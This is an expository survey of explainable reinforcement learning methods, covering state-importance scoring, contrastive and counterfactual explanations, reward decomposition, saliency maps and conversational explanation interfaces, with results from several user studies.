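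Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal ten steps away, with a discount of 0.99 per step. The state is worth 0.99¹⁰ = 0.904. A wrong turn that adds two steps is worth 0.99¹² = 0.886, so the gap is 0.018. In an open room, where the robot could take any of a dozen routes, this gap fairly reflects how little the turn matters. But the gap is also 0.018 in front of the only door to the goal, because a robot that walks past the door needs two extra steps to come back. The gap therefore doesn't show that the robot must go through the door to reach the goal.

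The gap also grows as the robot gets closer to the goal. With two steps left, the same mistake reduces the value from 0.980 to 0.961. A summary that selected moments by the size of the gap would therefore show the last stretch of carpet in preference to the door.

A Q-value measures how much an agent loses by taking one wrong action and then behaving sensibly, but an explanation of a plan needs to identify the steps that the plan depends on.

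### Steps the agent can't do without

Sakai and colleagues measure this dependence with a world model, so the robot can experiment without moving. For each state on its best path to the goal, it does the following:

1. It imagines taking a set number of random actions from that state. Each must change the state, and none may end the task.
2. It then imagines following its policy until it either reaches the goal or comes back to the state where it started.
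3. It repeats this many times. The state's importance is the share of trials in which it came back.

A robot that wanders away from the only door has to return to it, so the door's importance is close to 1. A spot in the middle of a room has an importance close to 0, because a robot that wanders away from it will usually take another route.

Sakai and colleagues interpret this number as an average causal effect, the change in an outcome when someone intervenes on its cause. The intervention is to allow or forbid the best action a in state s:

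effect = P(goal | a allowed in s) − P(goal | a forbidden in s)

The first term is 1 because the best path leads to the goal. In the second term, a trial that returns to s counts as a failure because the robot would be back where it needs the forbidden action. If 85 of 100 trials return to s, the second term is 0.15 and the effect is 1 − 0.15 = 0.85.

This interpretation is only approximate. Suppose a kitchen has two doors and the policy always uses the nearer one. After a few random steps the robot will return to that door, so the door will look necessary even though the other one would also work.

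Important states often come in runs, such as the approach to a door and the doorway itself. To avoid showing all of them, the method sets a threshold, in the experiments the average importance along the path. A state becomes a subgoal if its importance is above the threshold and the next state's is below it. With invented figures for the drink robot, the threshold is 0.49:

| Step | Importance | Subgoal? |
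|---|---|---|
| Cross the living room | 0.10 | |
| Go down the hall | 0.25 | |
| Enter the pantry | 0.85 | |
| Take a drink from the shelf | 0.95 | Yes |
| Cross the kitchen | 0.15 | |
| Take ice from the freezer | 0.90 | Yes |
| Carry the cup back | 0.20 | |

The last stage takes the user into account. The robot receives the sequence of actions the user expected, which doesn't reach the goal, and simulates it in its own world model. Any subgoals that this sequence misses are key points, and the robot shows only the first of these. A paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) criticises methods based on gaps or entropy for not taking the user into account, and proposes choosing examples by Bayesian inference instead.

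In the pantry case, however, the user's route misses both subgoals, so the robot would show itself taking a drink from the pantry shelf. This answers "what are you doing?" but leaves the user believing there is a can in the refrigerator, because the method can select only steps on the robot's own path, which never goes near the refrigerator. The method works when the user is wrong about something the robot will pass through, such as the position of a door.

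### The key-and-door experiments

Sakai and colleagues tested the method on that kind of mistake in a small grid where an agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a corner. Importance peaked at the key, around the door and at the goal, so these became the subgoals. When the method was given a route based on a wrong idea of where the door was, it chose "passing through the door" as its explanation.

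To test whether the subgoals were useful, the researchers gave an untrained agent an extra reward for reaching them. It learned the task faster with the key and door as subgoals than with two other steps from the path. Adding a second subgoal helped significantly, but adding more did not. Sakai and colleagues conclude that the method finds the minimum needed to understand the task. Ten training runs per condition in one grid are limited support for that conclusion, and an agent's learning from rewards is weak evidence of how well a person would understand an explanation.

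They then recruited 60 people aged 16 to 54. In the first experiment, each person saw the agent's starting position and one of three explanations: every step on the path, the subgoals, or random steps from the path. The pictures showed only the nine squares in front of the agent. Participants rated whether they could predict the route, whether the explanation was succinct, and how good it was overall.

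Subgoals scored higher than random steps on all three questions, and higher than the full path for succinctness. Overall ratings correlated strongly with being able to predict the route (r = 0.74) and hardly at all with succinctness (r = 0.08). The second figure seems to undermine the case for brevity, but it hides a difference between two groups of answers. These are the average overall ratings out of 5:

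| | Not succinct (1–3) | Succinct (4–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Could not predict the route (1–3) | 2.17 | 1.98 |
| Could predict the route (4–5) | 3.23 | 4.07 |

Only the difference in the bottom row is significant (p < 0.001). People valued brevity only when an explanation had told them what they needed. An agent should therefore make sure an explanation is sufficient before shortening it.

In the second experiment, participants watched what the agent had done, read what it would do next, and saw either all the key points or only the first. They found the single key point more succinct, but the two versions did not differ significantly in how well people understood the reason for the next action or in overall rating. Opinions of the single key point varied more (variance 1.45 versus 0.93). Some were content to know that the agent needed the key, while others wanted to know what came next.

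These results have two weaknesses. Participants said whether they could predict the route, but nobody checked their predictions. The researchers had also told them beforehand that the agent must fetch the key and go through the door, so the only new information in the subgoals was where the key and door were. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether subgoals can teach people what a task requires.

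### Large worlds and motorways

The method has to run many simulations for every state on the path, which Sakai and colleagues call a major constraint on real use. Running them in parallel would help, and so would a coarser world model that treats taking the key from the left or from the right as the same action. The method also needs discrete states that the robot and user share, and an accurate world model. If the model wrongly includes a second door, the real one will look unimportant.

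The importance score also fails where agents rarely revisit a state. A car that drives past its motorway exit can't turn round, so it almost never returns to the exit in simulation. The exit's importance is therefore close to 0, even though missing it may add half an hour to the journey.

Sakai and colleagues suggest instead comparing the expected reward when the action is allowed with the expected reward when it is forbidden. This would identify the exit, because the detour takes extra time. It would also identify the door if the ban lasts for the whole task. A robot that may never go through the only door gets no reward, so the difference there is 0.904, compared with about 0.018 in the open room. They did not test this version.

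Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, tested a related measure, the reward an agent can expect to lose if it takes n random actions and then returns to its policy. It would identify the exit but not the door, because the robot can go back. The measure is mainly useful for supervision. Since computing it requires repeated simulation, they use a quick substitute, such as the gap between the best and worst action, and learn from past runs how much loss usually goes with each value of the substitute. They convert the result into a safety margin, the number of random actions an agent can probably take before it loses more than a set amount. In the Atari game Beamrider, 47% of the agent's losses fell within the lowest 5% of safety margins, so someone who watched only those moments could have had a chance to prevent almost half the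 losses.

### Decisive steps in newer agents

Another approach trains a second network to find the important moments. As *RICE* (2024) describes it, StateMask learns when it can replace an agent's actions with random ones without changing the final reward. States where it can't are considered important. In *MAGIC-MASK*, Maliha and Hougen (2025) extend this to several agents, which share their findings so that they don't all test the same states. They report that their method identifies critical states more faithfully than earlier methods in tasks that include simulated motorway driving and football.

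Few of these newer methods have been tested with users. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) is an exception. In that study, 20 participants answered questions better with summaries of how several agents coordinate than with a baseline. They rated the summaries slightly more complete, but no better in other respects.

Language models that work as agents also take many steps that hardly matter. *CARL* (2025) examined one that answers questions by using a search engine and reading the results. At each of 294 states from 70 tasks, the researchers had the agent choose its action again several times, let it carry on as usual after each choice, and compared the final rewards. In more than half the states, the choice had almost no effect on the reward. In around 10%, it had a large effect, with a standard deviation in reward above 0.4.

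The agent's choices had higher entropy in the critical states, the opposite of what Huang and colleagues assume. Their agents had learned to act randomly only where it was harmless. A developer who used their entropy rule to choose which of this agent's moments to show would select the wrong ones.

When a run fails, the user may want to see the step that caused the failure. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) has a language model read the whole run and find the error without which the agent could have succeeded. If the agent repeated a bad strategy, the model must choose the step that introduced the strategy. It should not normally choose any of the first three steps, because agents are often still exploring then. This resembles Sakai and colleagues' causal test, except that the model judges what would have happened instead of simulating it.

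Such judgements can miss steps. *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) used another key-and-door task, in which an agent walks nine steps to a key, picks it up, walks nine more and opens a door. The paper defines a critical state as one where changing the policy would improve performance most. A language model asked to name the critical state found only the moment the agent picks up the key. The paper's method, which scores each state using an updated policy, also found some earlier steps towards the key. The peaks in its scores matched those calculated from the correct policy.

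## How can an agent answer "why this and not that"?

A user can't tell from a clip of the drink robot at the pantry shelf why it didn't go to the refrigerator instead. Researchers call the agent's action the "fact" and the alternative the user has in mind the "foil".

### How the foil narrows the answer

A complete answer would list every cause of the trip, from the user's request to the layout of the house. A contrastive answer needs only what separates the fact from the foil:

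| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Why the pantry and not the refrigerator? | The refrigerator is empty. |
| Why the pantry and not the shop? | The shop is much further away. |
| Why go to the pantry and not stay here? | You asked for a drink. |

All three answers are true, but none of them would satisfy someone who had asked one of the other questions.

Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) note in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* that a contrast makes sense only if the fact and the foil have a lot in common. They also distinguish contrastive explanations, which consider a different outcome (such as a trip to the refrigerator), from counterfactual ones, which consider a different cause (such as a can on the refrigerator shelf).

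One experiment gives a reason for caution about contrastive explanations. Participants memorised the simple rule that a player called Alice followed in a maze, then used decision trees to predict another agent's moves. A complete tree gave the agent's action at every leaf, while some leaves of a contrastive tree indicated only that the agent would do the same as Alice. The 51 people in the analysis answered faster with the complete tree when both trees were large and when the complete tree was the smaller one. The contrastive tree had no significant advantage even when it was about half the size of the complete tree.

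Narayanan and colleagues suggest that keeping Alice's rule in mind took extra effort. Someone who asks about the refrigerator doesn't need to make that effort, because the foil is their own idea. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against making users learn a foil than against answering the question they asked.

### Simulating the alternative

One way to answer is to work out what would happen if the agent did what the user suggests. Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, do this in four steps:

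1. Turn the user's suggestion into a policy by adding a bonus to the Q-values of the suggested actions.
2. Use a model of the environment to simulate both this foil policy and the agent's own policy.
3. Translate the simulated states and actions into situations and outcomes that people have named in advance.
4. Report the differences.

The first step uses the formula

Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a)

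where Q_t is the value the agent has learned, Q_I is the bonus, and Q_f is the value the foil policy uses. The bonus is large enough for the suggested action to win, but it shrinks with distance d from the agent's current state, in proportion to e^(−(d/σ)²). The constant σ sets how quickly it shrinks. At a distance of 2σ, only about 2% of it is left.

The drink robot values the pantry at 6.2 and the refrigerator at 4.6. A bonus of 2 raises the refrigerator to 6.6, so the simulated robot goes there first. By the time it finds the shelf empty, the bonus has faded and the learned policy takes it to the pantry. The robot can then correct the user's mistaken belief by saying, "If I went to the refrigerator, I would find it empty and have to go to the pantry anyway."

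The answer depends on which differences the agent reports. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest listing either the consequences that only the agent's own policy has or those unique to each policy. In the kitchen example, the first list would be empty because the robot pours a drink and adds ice on both routes. The empty refrigerator would appear only in the second list.

The researchers showed 82 people pairs of sample explanations for an agent that has to avoid traps and a monster. Participants preferred explanations that gave plenty of information and covered the agent's strategy, not just its next action. They may have preferred hearing about strategy because the task was so simple that the best next action was usually obvious. The survey also didn't test participants' understanding.

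Someone still has to translate the user's question into a bonus. *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a language model for this. If a user wants to know whether a simple on-off controller would do as well as the agent, the language model writes that controller as code. The system then simulates it and compares the resulting states and rewards with the agent's. It can also turn a loose description of behaviour into numerical adjustments. This makes asking questions much easier, but if the language model misinterprets a question, the user will get a comparison they did not ask for.

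### Tracing the causes

A simulation shows what would happen, but not which variables cause it. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) uses a causal graph to show these causes. The graph's points are variables that describe the task, and its arrows show which variables affect which others when the agent takes a particular action. People draw the arrows, and the program learns the size of each effect from the agent's experience.

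The main example is a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build bases and armies. The agent has four actions and nine variables. At one point the agent has one supply depot and chooses to build another, and the user asks why it isn't building barracks.

The program first follows the arrows from the chosen action to the rewards. It then works out when barracks would have been the better choice, and finds that the agent would need three depots. The other variables are the same in both cases, so the program reports only the difference in depots. Its answer is that building a supply depot is more desirable because it increases the number of depots, with the goal of destroying more enemy units and buildings.

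The answer would be more useful if it included the numbers, as in "I have one depot and want three before I build barracks." It also leaves out how depots help to destroy enemies, which a novice may need to know. In the graph, they help by affecting the size of the army, but the program drops army size because it is the same in both cases.

Madumal and colleagues tested the explanations on 120 people in four equal groups. Participants watched five short clips of the game, and those in the explanation groups could ask why the agent had or hadn't taken an action. All participants then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips. A correct prediction earned two points, "I don't know" earned one, and a wrong prediction earned none.

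| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal graph | 10.90 |
| Causal graph with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| Variables the action was likely to increase | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

People who got explanations from the basic causal graph scored significantly higher than those who got no explanation (p = 0.006) or the list of variables (p = 0.034). Explanations from the more detailed graph did not raise scores significantly. Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so people who saw no explanation had learned very little from watching. The explanations did not significantly affect trust.

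The study shows that causal explanations helped people predict this agent. It doesn't show how much the contrast contributed, because participants could ask both "why" and "why not" questions. The approach also suits some tasks better than others. To check the learned effects, the researchers used them to predict the agent's actions. The best version was right 94.7% of the time in StarCraft, 72.1% in LunarLander and only 56.9% for a simulated walking robot, whose continuous movements the method can't handle accurately.

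*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) presents a method that also learns the causal arrows between variables and works with continuous actions. People still have to specify the variables.

### Splitting the value of an action

When a choice involves a trade-off, the user wants to know what decided it. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019) have the agent learn a separate Q-value for each source of reward, and these add up to the ordinary Q-value.

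Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and its designers reward speed, safety and low fuel use:

| | Speed | Safety | Fuel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 6 | −1 | −1 | 4 |
| Right | 8 | −6 | −1 | 1 |
| Left minus right | −2 | +5 | 0 | +3 |

Going left scores 3 higher overall. To find the shortest sufficient reason, the method adds up the disadvantages of going left, which come to 2, and then looks for the smallest set of advantages that outweighs them. Safety is enough on its own, because its advantage is 5. The robot can therefore say that left is slower but much safer, without mentioning fuel.

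With more sources of reward, the method also selects which disadvantages to mention. Suppose an action has advantages of 5, 3 and 1 and disadvantages of 6 and 1. The disadvantages total 7, so the agent has to cite the advantages of 5 and 3 to outweigh them. To show why it needs both, it removes the 3 and looks for the fewest disadvantages that outweigh the remaining 5. The disadvantage of 6 is enough, so the explanation contains three reasons instead of five.

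The method is much less helpful in the pantry case. The robot earns 10 for the drink and −1 per walk, with a discount factor of 0.9. Going straight to the pantry takes two walks, and trying the refrigerator first takes three:

| | Drink | Walking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pantry | 8.1 | −1.9 | 6.2 |
| Refrigerator first | 7.3 | −2.7 | 4.6 |
| Difference | +0.8 | +0.8 | +1.6 |

Both differences favour the pantry, so there is no disadvantage to outweigh and the smallest sufficient set of reasons is empty. The robot can only say that the pantry is better in every respect. Splitting the reward explains an agent's priorities, but not the facts it considered.

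The separate values can also mislead people if each is calculated as if the agent will go on to do whatever is best for that one source of reward, as in an earlier method. Juozapaitis and colleagues tested this method in a grid containing gold and treasure. The agent stood directly below the treasure and kept walking into a wall, because taking the treasure would end the game. Its value for gold was calculated as if it would collect the gold later, and its value for treasure as if it would still take the treasure, but it got neither.

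The solution is to update every value on the assumption that the agent will next take the action with the highest total. The separate values then provably converge to the correct ones if the agent stores them in a table, but the proof does not cover neural networks.

In LunarLander, the developers were surprised to learn from the separate values that the agent's decisions depended almost entirely on shaping rewards, which designers add to guide learning (for example, a reward for approaching the landing pad). The rewards for landing safely and not crashing hardly mattered, even close to the ground.

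Non-experts can use this information too. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) had 124 people watch an agent choose targets in a strategy game and then describe how it made its decisions. Each person saw bar charts of the separate values, saliency maps (which highlight the parts of the input that affected a value), both, or neither. Those who saw both gave significantly better descriptions than those who saw neither (p = 0.005). Across all the groups, people who saw the bar charts did better than those who didn't (p = 0.012).

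Eight participants, all of whom had seen the bar charts, noticed that the agent expected penalties for harming its allies even when it was attacking enemies. Anderson and colleagues traced this error to the random moves the agent had made while exploring. Some of those moves would have hit allies, and the agent's learned values reflected them, although the trained agent attacked allies only when it had no other option.

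### Changing the situation instead of the action

A counterfactual state is a situation, similar to the real one, in which the agent would have acted differently. For example, the explanation "If there had been a can in the refrigerator, I would have gone there" shows the user directly which fact mattered. Saulières notes that counterfactual methods are still under-represented in explainable reinforcement learning.

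In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) produce counterfactual states as pictures. They train a neural network to redraw the screen of an Atari game, with the agent's action probabilities as a separate input. To explain a move, they look for a small change in the agent's internal representation that makes the agent prefer another action, then have the network draw the corresponding screen.

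Researchers tested the pictures with two agents that play Space Invaders, in which a ship shoots at descending aliens. One agent couldn't see its own ship. Both scored about the same, and people couldn't reliably tell them apart by watching. In the pictures generated for the flawed agent, the ship never moved. Of 30 participants, 17 identified the flawed agent after watching videos, and 27 did after also studying the pictures. None identified the specific flaw from the videos, but 60% did with the pictures.

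Another 30 people saw real screens instead. For each situation, the researchers searched 25 million recorded frames for the most similar one in which the agent acted differently. The number who identified the flawed agent fell from 19 to 14, which was not a significant change. The closest real frame often differed in many irrelevant ways, so viewers could not tell which difference mattered. This comparison also makes it unlikely that the first group improved just because they had more time to think.

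A more serious problem with generated pictures is that the agent may not act differently when shown them. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) reports that pictures from Olson and colleagues' method led the agent to the intended action in only 17% to 28% of cases. Its own method raised this to between 46% and 70%. The test may understate how well both methods work, because the agents normally see four successive frames and the researchers had to give them four copies of one picture.

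The paper also describes a study in which 81 people tried to identify which objects mattered most to three Pac-Man agents. Those who saw the new method's pictures averaged 1.65 correct answers out of three, compared with 0.80 for people who saw no counterfactuals (p = 0.001). They were no better at choosing which agent should play for them, and no more satisfied. People therefore learned something about the agents even though the pictures often misrepresented what the agents would do. A picture can draw attention to the right object even if the change it shows to that object would not have changed the agent's action.

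An alternative is to search for states the agent could reach. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) compared one generative method with three search methods on an agent that moves bicycles between five hire stations. They checked whether each counterfactual was plausible, for example whether every station had room for its bicycles.

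| | Generative method | Search methods |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible states | 82% | 100% |
| Time per explanation | under 0.001 seconds | 35 to 191 seconds |
| Training beforehand | about 14 hours | none |
| Share of features changed | 69% | 31% to 59% |

A user in the kitchen won't wait three minutes for an answer. The last row is also a problem, because even the method that changed the fewest features altered about 12 of the 38 in each state, far too many for a useful sentence. The study had no human participants.

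One of the search methods looks for future events that would change the agent's choice, and another looks for past events that would have changed it. Both search through the agent's own actions, so the drink robot might find that it would have gone to the refrigerator if it had restocked the shelves the night before. It would be less likely to find the explanation the user needs, which is that the brother took the last can.

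### Running a world model backwards

Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, generate counterfactual states with a reverse world model. Given an action and its result, this model predicts what the world looked like beforehand, whereas an ordinary world model predicts forwards.

They add it to DreamerV3, an existing method for training agents with a world model. The reverse model learns from the same recordings as the forward one, after three changes:

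1. They remove the rewards and the signals that show whether the task continues.
2. They reverse the order of the recordings.
3. They shift the actions by one step, so that each image is next to the action that led to it.

The reverse model then learns to reconstruct the previous image, and training reduces the difference between its reconstruction and the real one.

To explain a choice, the system starts with the action the user wanted. The forward model predicts the result of that action, and the reverse model works back from the result to an earlier state. The system then shows the user this state as a picture of what the agent expected the world to look like. If the user wanted the drink robot to take a can from the refrigerator, the picture should show a refrigerator with a can in it.

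This probably works because the recordings mostly show the agent taking each action where it made sense, so the models tend to generate similar situations. If both models were perfect, running the action forwards and then backwards would return the real, empty refrigerator. The reverse model's training doesn't include a check that the agent would choose the action in the generated state, but developers could check this by giving that state to the policy.

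Singh and colleagues tested the pictures in an online trial with 70 people. Participants watched an agent try to make coffee in a simple two-dimensional world, where the recipes included ingredients such as lava so that nobody could rely on common sense. In each of four scenarios, the researchers had changed something in the world and the agent failed or worked inefficiently. All participants saw a video and four snapshots. The 37 people in the explanation group also saw a generated picture next to each snapshot, showing what the agent had expected.

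Participants then identified the cause by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it. Guessing would get both right about 6% of the time.

| What had changed | Correct with explanations | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| A non-essential object was missing | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| An essential object had moved | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| An essential object was blocked | 62.2% | 27.3% |
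| An essential object was missing | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| All scenarios | 64.9% | 26.5% |

The difference was significant in every scenario. People who received explanations also reported more satisfaction (p = 0.004), more trust (p = 0.034) and less mental effort (p < 0.001). They took about as long as the others, around three and a half minutes per scenario.

This is strong evidence that the pictures helped people find the cause of a failure, but the task was unusually favourable. The researchers needed agents that would fail when something moved, so they deliberately overfitted them, training each one in a single fixed world until it could handle little else. Each agent's expectations therefore closely matched one layout, and participants could find the cause by comparing two pictures. An agent trained in thousands of kitchens would have no single expected layout, and its picture might differ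 from the real kitchen in many ways unrelated to the failure.

The control group received no explanation, so the trial doesn't show whether a generated picture is better than, say, a photograph of the kitchen where the agent trained. Singh and colleagues hope that users will change the environment to get the behaviour they want, such as by putting an object back, but participants only had to name the cause.

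### What people have to supply

All these methods depend on something that people provide in advance:

| Method | What people must provide |
|---|---|
| Simulating the alternative | Names for situations and outcomes, and a foil the program can simulate |
| Causal graph | The variables and usually the arrows between them |
| Splitting the reward | A reward made up of named parts |
| Generating a counterfactual state | States a person can read, such as game screens |
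| Searching for a counterfactual state | Readable features and a simulator that can restart from any state |
| Reverse world model | Readable images and the action the user wanted |

If a user asks only "Why the pantry?", the agent also has to work out the foil. Some of the sample explanations in van der Waa and colleagues' survey used the agent's second-best action as the foil, which requires no knowledge of the user. But the user may never have considered that action. A better guess is the action that the user model predicts.

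### Alternatives the agent has hardly tried

A good agent soon stops doing things that don't work, so it often has the least experience with the actions its users ask about. If the drink robot has rarely opened the refrigerator, its world model may predict the contents badly, and its Q-value for going there may be wrong. Juozapaitis and colleagues point out that comparing two actions requires accurate values for the rejected one, so the agent must keep exploring while it learns.

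Errors can be harder to spot further from the training data. In Seaquest, a game with one submarine, Olson and colleagues' network once drew two, although it had never seen such a screen. Most players would notice that mistake, but they would be less likely to notice if a picture showed a plausible kitchen in which the robot would not have acted differently. Causal graphs carry a similar risk because a formula fitted to armies of 20 units will still produce an answer for an army of 200.

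The reverse world model has the same limit. Singh and colleagues warn that its predictions may be poor for states unlike those the agent usually visited in training, and that world models tend to forget events that don't matter to the policy. They suggest making agents explore more widely. That would help with a refrigerator, but it can't cover every alternative a user might think of. An agent should therefore also check how much experience it has of the foil before it answers. If the user asks why it didn't look in the garage, the only accurate answer may be that it has never looked for drinks there.

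## In what form and at what time should an explanation be given?

Once the drink robot has worked out that its user needs to know about the missing can and the ice, it must put those facts in a form the user will understand and choose when to deliver them. Sakai and Nagai note that researchers had studied what an agent should say but had done almost no work on tone, approach or style of interaction.

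### Turning a policy into sentences

Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, describe a system that lets a robot answer its co-workers' questions about its policy. To answer "When do you go to the pantry?", the robot does the following:

1. It collects the states in which its policy chooses that action.
2. It describes each state with predicates, which are yes/no statements that people have named in advance.
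3. It looks for a short logical formula that is true in those states and false in all others, and turns the formula into a sentence.

Here is an invented example with three predicates:

| Can in the refrigerator? | Ice in the freezer? | Hall light on? | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | Pantry |
| No | Yes | No | Pantry |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Refrigerator |
| No | No | Yes | Shop |

The robot goes to the pantry in the first two states, which differ only in the hall light, so the formula can omit the light. It must keep the other two predicates, because without them it would also cover the trip to the refrigerator or the shop. The robot can then say, "I go to the pantry when there is no can in the refrigerator and there is ice in the freezer."

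This sentence happens to contain both facts the user needs, but the robot would say the same to someone who already knew about the ice. Like a decision tree, the sentence also describes when the robot does something, but people have to work out why.

The method doesn't depend on how the robot makes its decisions. Hayes and Shah applied it to hand-written rules, to reinforcement learning with a table of values, and to deep reinforcement learning. However, the predicates limit what it can explain. Suppose the robot goes to the shop whenever the pantry is locked, but no predicate mentions the lock. Two states will have the same description but different actions, and no formula can fit both. A robot could at least detect this clash and tell people that its predicates can't describe the difference.

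Sakai and Nagai also describe systems that don't use the formula. Upol Ehsan, Devleena Das and their colleagues trained neural networks to translate a record of an agent's states directly into an explanation. The wording can be more natural, but the translation doesn't guarantee that the explanation matches what produced the action.

### Marking what influenced an action

Agents that learn from images can also explain themselves with a saliency map, which highlights influential parts of the image. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, compute one by blurring a small patch of the screen and measuring how much the agent's output changes:

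saliency of a patch = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

Here I is the original screen, I′ is the screen with the patch blurred, and π gives the scores that the network converts into action probabilities. Suppose the scores for two actions are 2.0 and 0.5, and blurring the ball changes them to 1.0 and 1.5. The changes are −1 and +1, so the ball's saliency is ½ × (1 + 1) = 1. The researchers repeat this for a patch centred on every fifth pixel in each direction, or 256 patches on a screen of 80 by 80 pixels. They blur patches instead of covering them with grey squares because the network may react to the edges that a square adds.

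One of their agents won over 95% of its games of Pong, often with a shot its computer opponent couldn't return. After watching it play, the researchers thought it was luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming for the top. But as the agent lined up the shot, the map highlighted almost nothing, not even the ball, except the agent's own paddle. They concluded that the agent had memorised a sequence of moves that worked because this opponent and the ball always behaved the same way.

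Greydanus and colleagues also trained agents to cheat. They added pixels to the top of the screen that encoded an expert's choice of action, so an agent could do well by copying the expert. They report that saliency maps helped non-experts detect agents that were succeeding for the wrong reasons. Saliency maps work well for this because highlighted pixels in a part of the screen where nothing happens give a viewer reason to be suspicious, even if the viewer doesn't know how the agent uses them.

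Saliency maps are much weaker evidence of what an agent is trying to do. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 papers that used these maps as evidence. In 40 cases the researchers used the map to propose or support an explanation of the behaviour, but only three claims came with further experimental evidence. Some claims were impossible to test, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

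Atrey and colleagues then tested a popular claim about Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball off a paddle to break through a wall of bricks. Maps often highlight a gap in the wall, and people take this to mean that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. The researchers flipped the bricks from left to right. If the agent aimed at tunnels in general, the map should have highlighted the tunnel just as strongly in its new position. It did not, even when they flipped the ball and paddle too. The original map may still have been right about which pixels mattered, but people had inferred a general strategy that it did not show.

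Huber, Limmer and André (2021) point out in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* that a Q-value reflects both how good the situation is and how good the action is, so a saliency map can also be ambiguous. A map for the drink robot might highlight a staircase because falling would be costly, even though the stairs have no bearing on the choice between the pantry and the refrigerator. They compared five methods on four games, checking whether each map depended on what the agent had learned and whether the highlighted areas affected the agent's output. The most faithful method varied with the situation.

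For the pantry trip, a map has two further drawbacks. It could highlight the refrigerator shelf but not show that the shelf was empty. And if the robot saw the brother take the can that morning, the crucial information isn't in the current image. Greydanus and colleagues acknowledge that memory matters for agents like theirs, but offer only preliminary experiments on it. Saliency maps are therefore more suitable for a developer looking for hypotheses to test than for a user waiting for a drink. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) develops them further as a tool for developers by measuring how the focus of an agent's maps shifts during training.

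Video clips show behaviour in context, but they take time to watch, and their value depends on which situations they include. Robots can also project their intended movements onto their surroundings or display them in augmented reality. Sakai and Nagai present this as a way to answer "What are you going to do?". A line on the floor leading to the pantry would show the user where the robot was heading and help them keep out of its way, but it would not answer their question about the refrigerator.

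### Letting the user steer

In a dialogue, the user can ask about whatever is still unclear. *Explain Yourself* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018) describes MIRIAM, a chat interface for people who supervise underwater vehicles remotely. An expert watched recordings of missions and explained aloud what the vehicle was doing. The researchers used these comments to build a decision tree of possible reasons for each behaviour. When an operator asks a question, MIRIAM checks the tree against the mission so far and fills in a sentence template, adding a confidence level of "high", "medium" or "low".

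In one example, the operator asks why the vehicle is spiralling up. MIRIAM gives two possible reasons, each with medium confidence: it is getting a GPS fix, or it is moving to a safe depth. When the operator asks again later, MIRIAM has enough information to give the GPS fix as the reason with high confidence. The operator can also ask why the vehicle is not getting a GPS fix, and learn that it isn't allowed to during that part of the mission.

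Stating confidence is sensible, but Chiyah Garcia and colleagues report informal feedback that such wording may make operators trust the system less. They left a proper evaluation to future work. The tree also records how an expert interprets the vehicle's behaviour, which may differ from how its software chose the action. The tree suits operators because the expert is one of them, but a household robot wouldn't have this advantage.

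Language models now allow much freer conversation. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps people make better decisions. Their study concerns planning, not reinforcement learning. A conventional program computes the plans, and the explanations are about which goals conflict. For example, if there isn't time both to cook dinner and to take the children to a match, the program can work out that the user must give up one. The language model translates the user's question into a formal query and puts the program's answer into ordinary language.

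The researchers asked 131 lay participants to plan a family's afternoon. The task had 19 possible goals, each worth points, and 224 minimal conflicts, which are sets of goals that can't all be met but could be if any one were dropped. Participants had 15 minutes to find the most valuable achievable combination, worth 27 points. One group could type questions or pick from the model's suggestions, while the other chose from fixed questions and got template answers.

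| | Language model (66 people) | Templates (65 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average points | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| Found the best combination | 15.2% | 13.8% |
| Average time in minutes | 13.9 | 14.0 |
| Average number of questions | 11.4 | 22.8 |

The language model didn't significantly improve people's plans, but people rated it significantly more helpful and asked half as many questions. They asked fewer partly because one question, such as whether any other goals would fit, could trigger a separate query for every remaining goal. On average, their 11.4 questions led to 41.7 queries, so they got more information with less effort.

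In the language model group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher (r = 0.33), but the other group showed no such link. This might mean that asking more questions helped people plan, or just that more motivated people both asked more and planned better. Lay users in an earlier pilot had struggled to think of questions, so the researchers added suggestions, and participants took 61.7% of their questions from these. An agent that explains itself only when people think of good questions may therefore go a long time without explaining anything.

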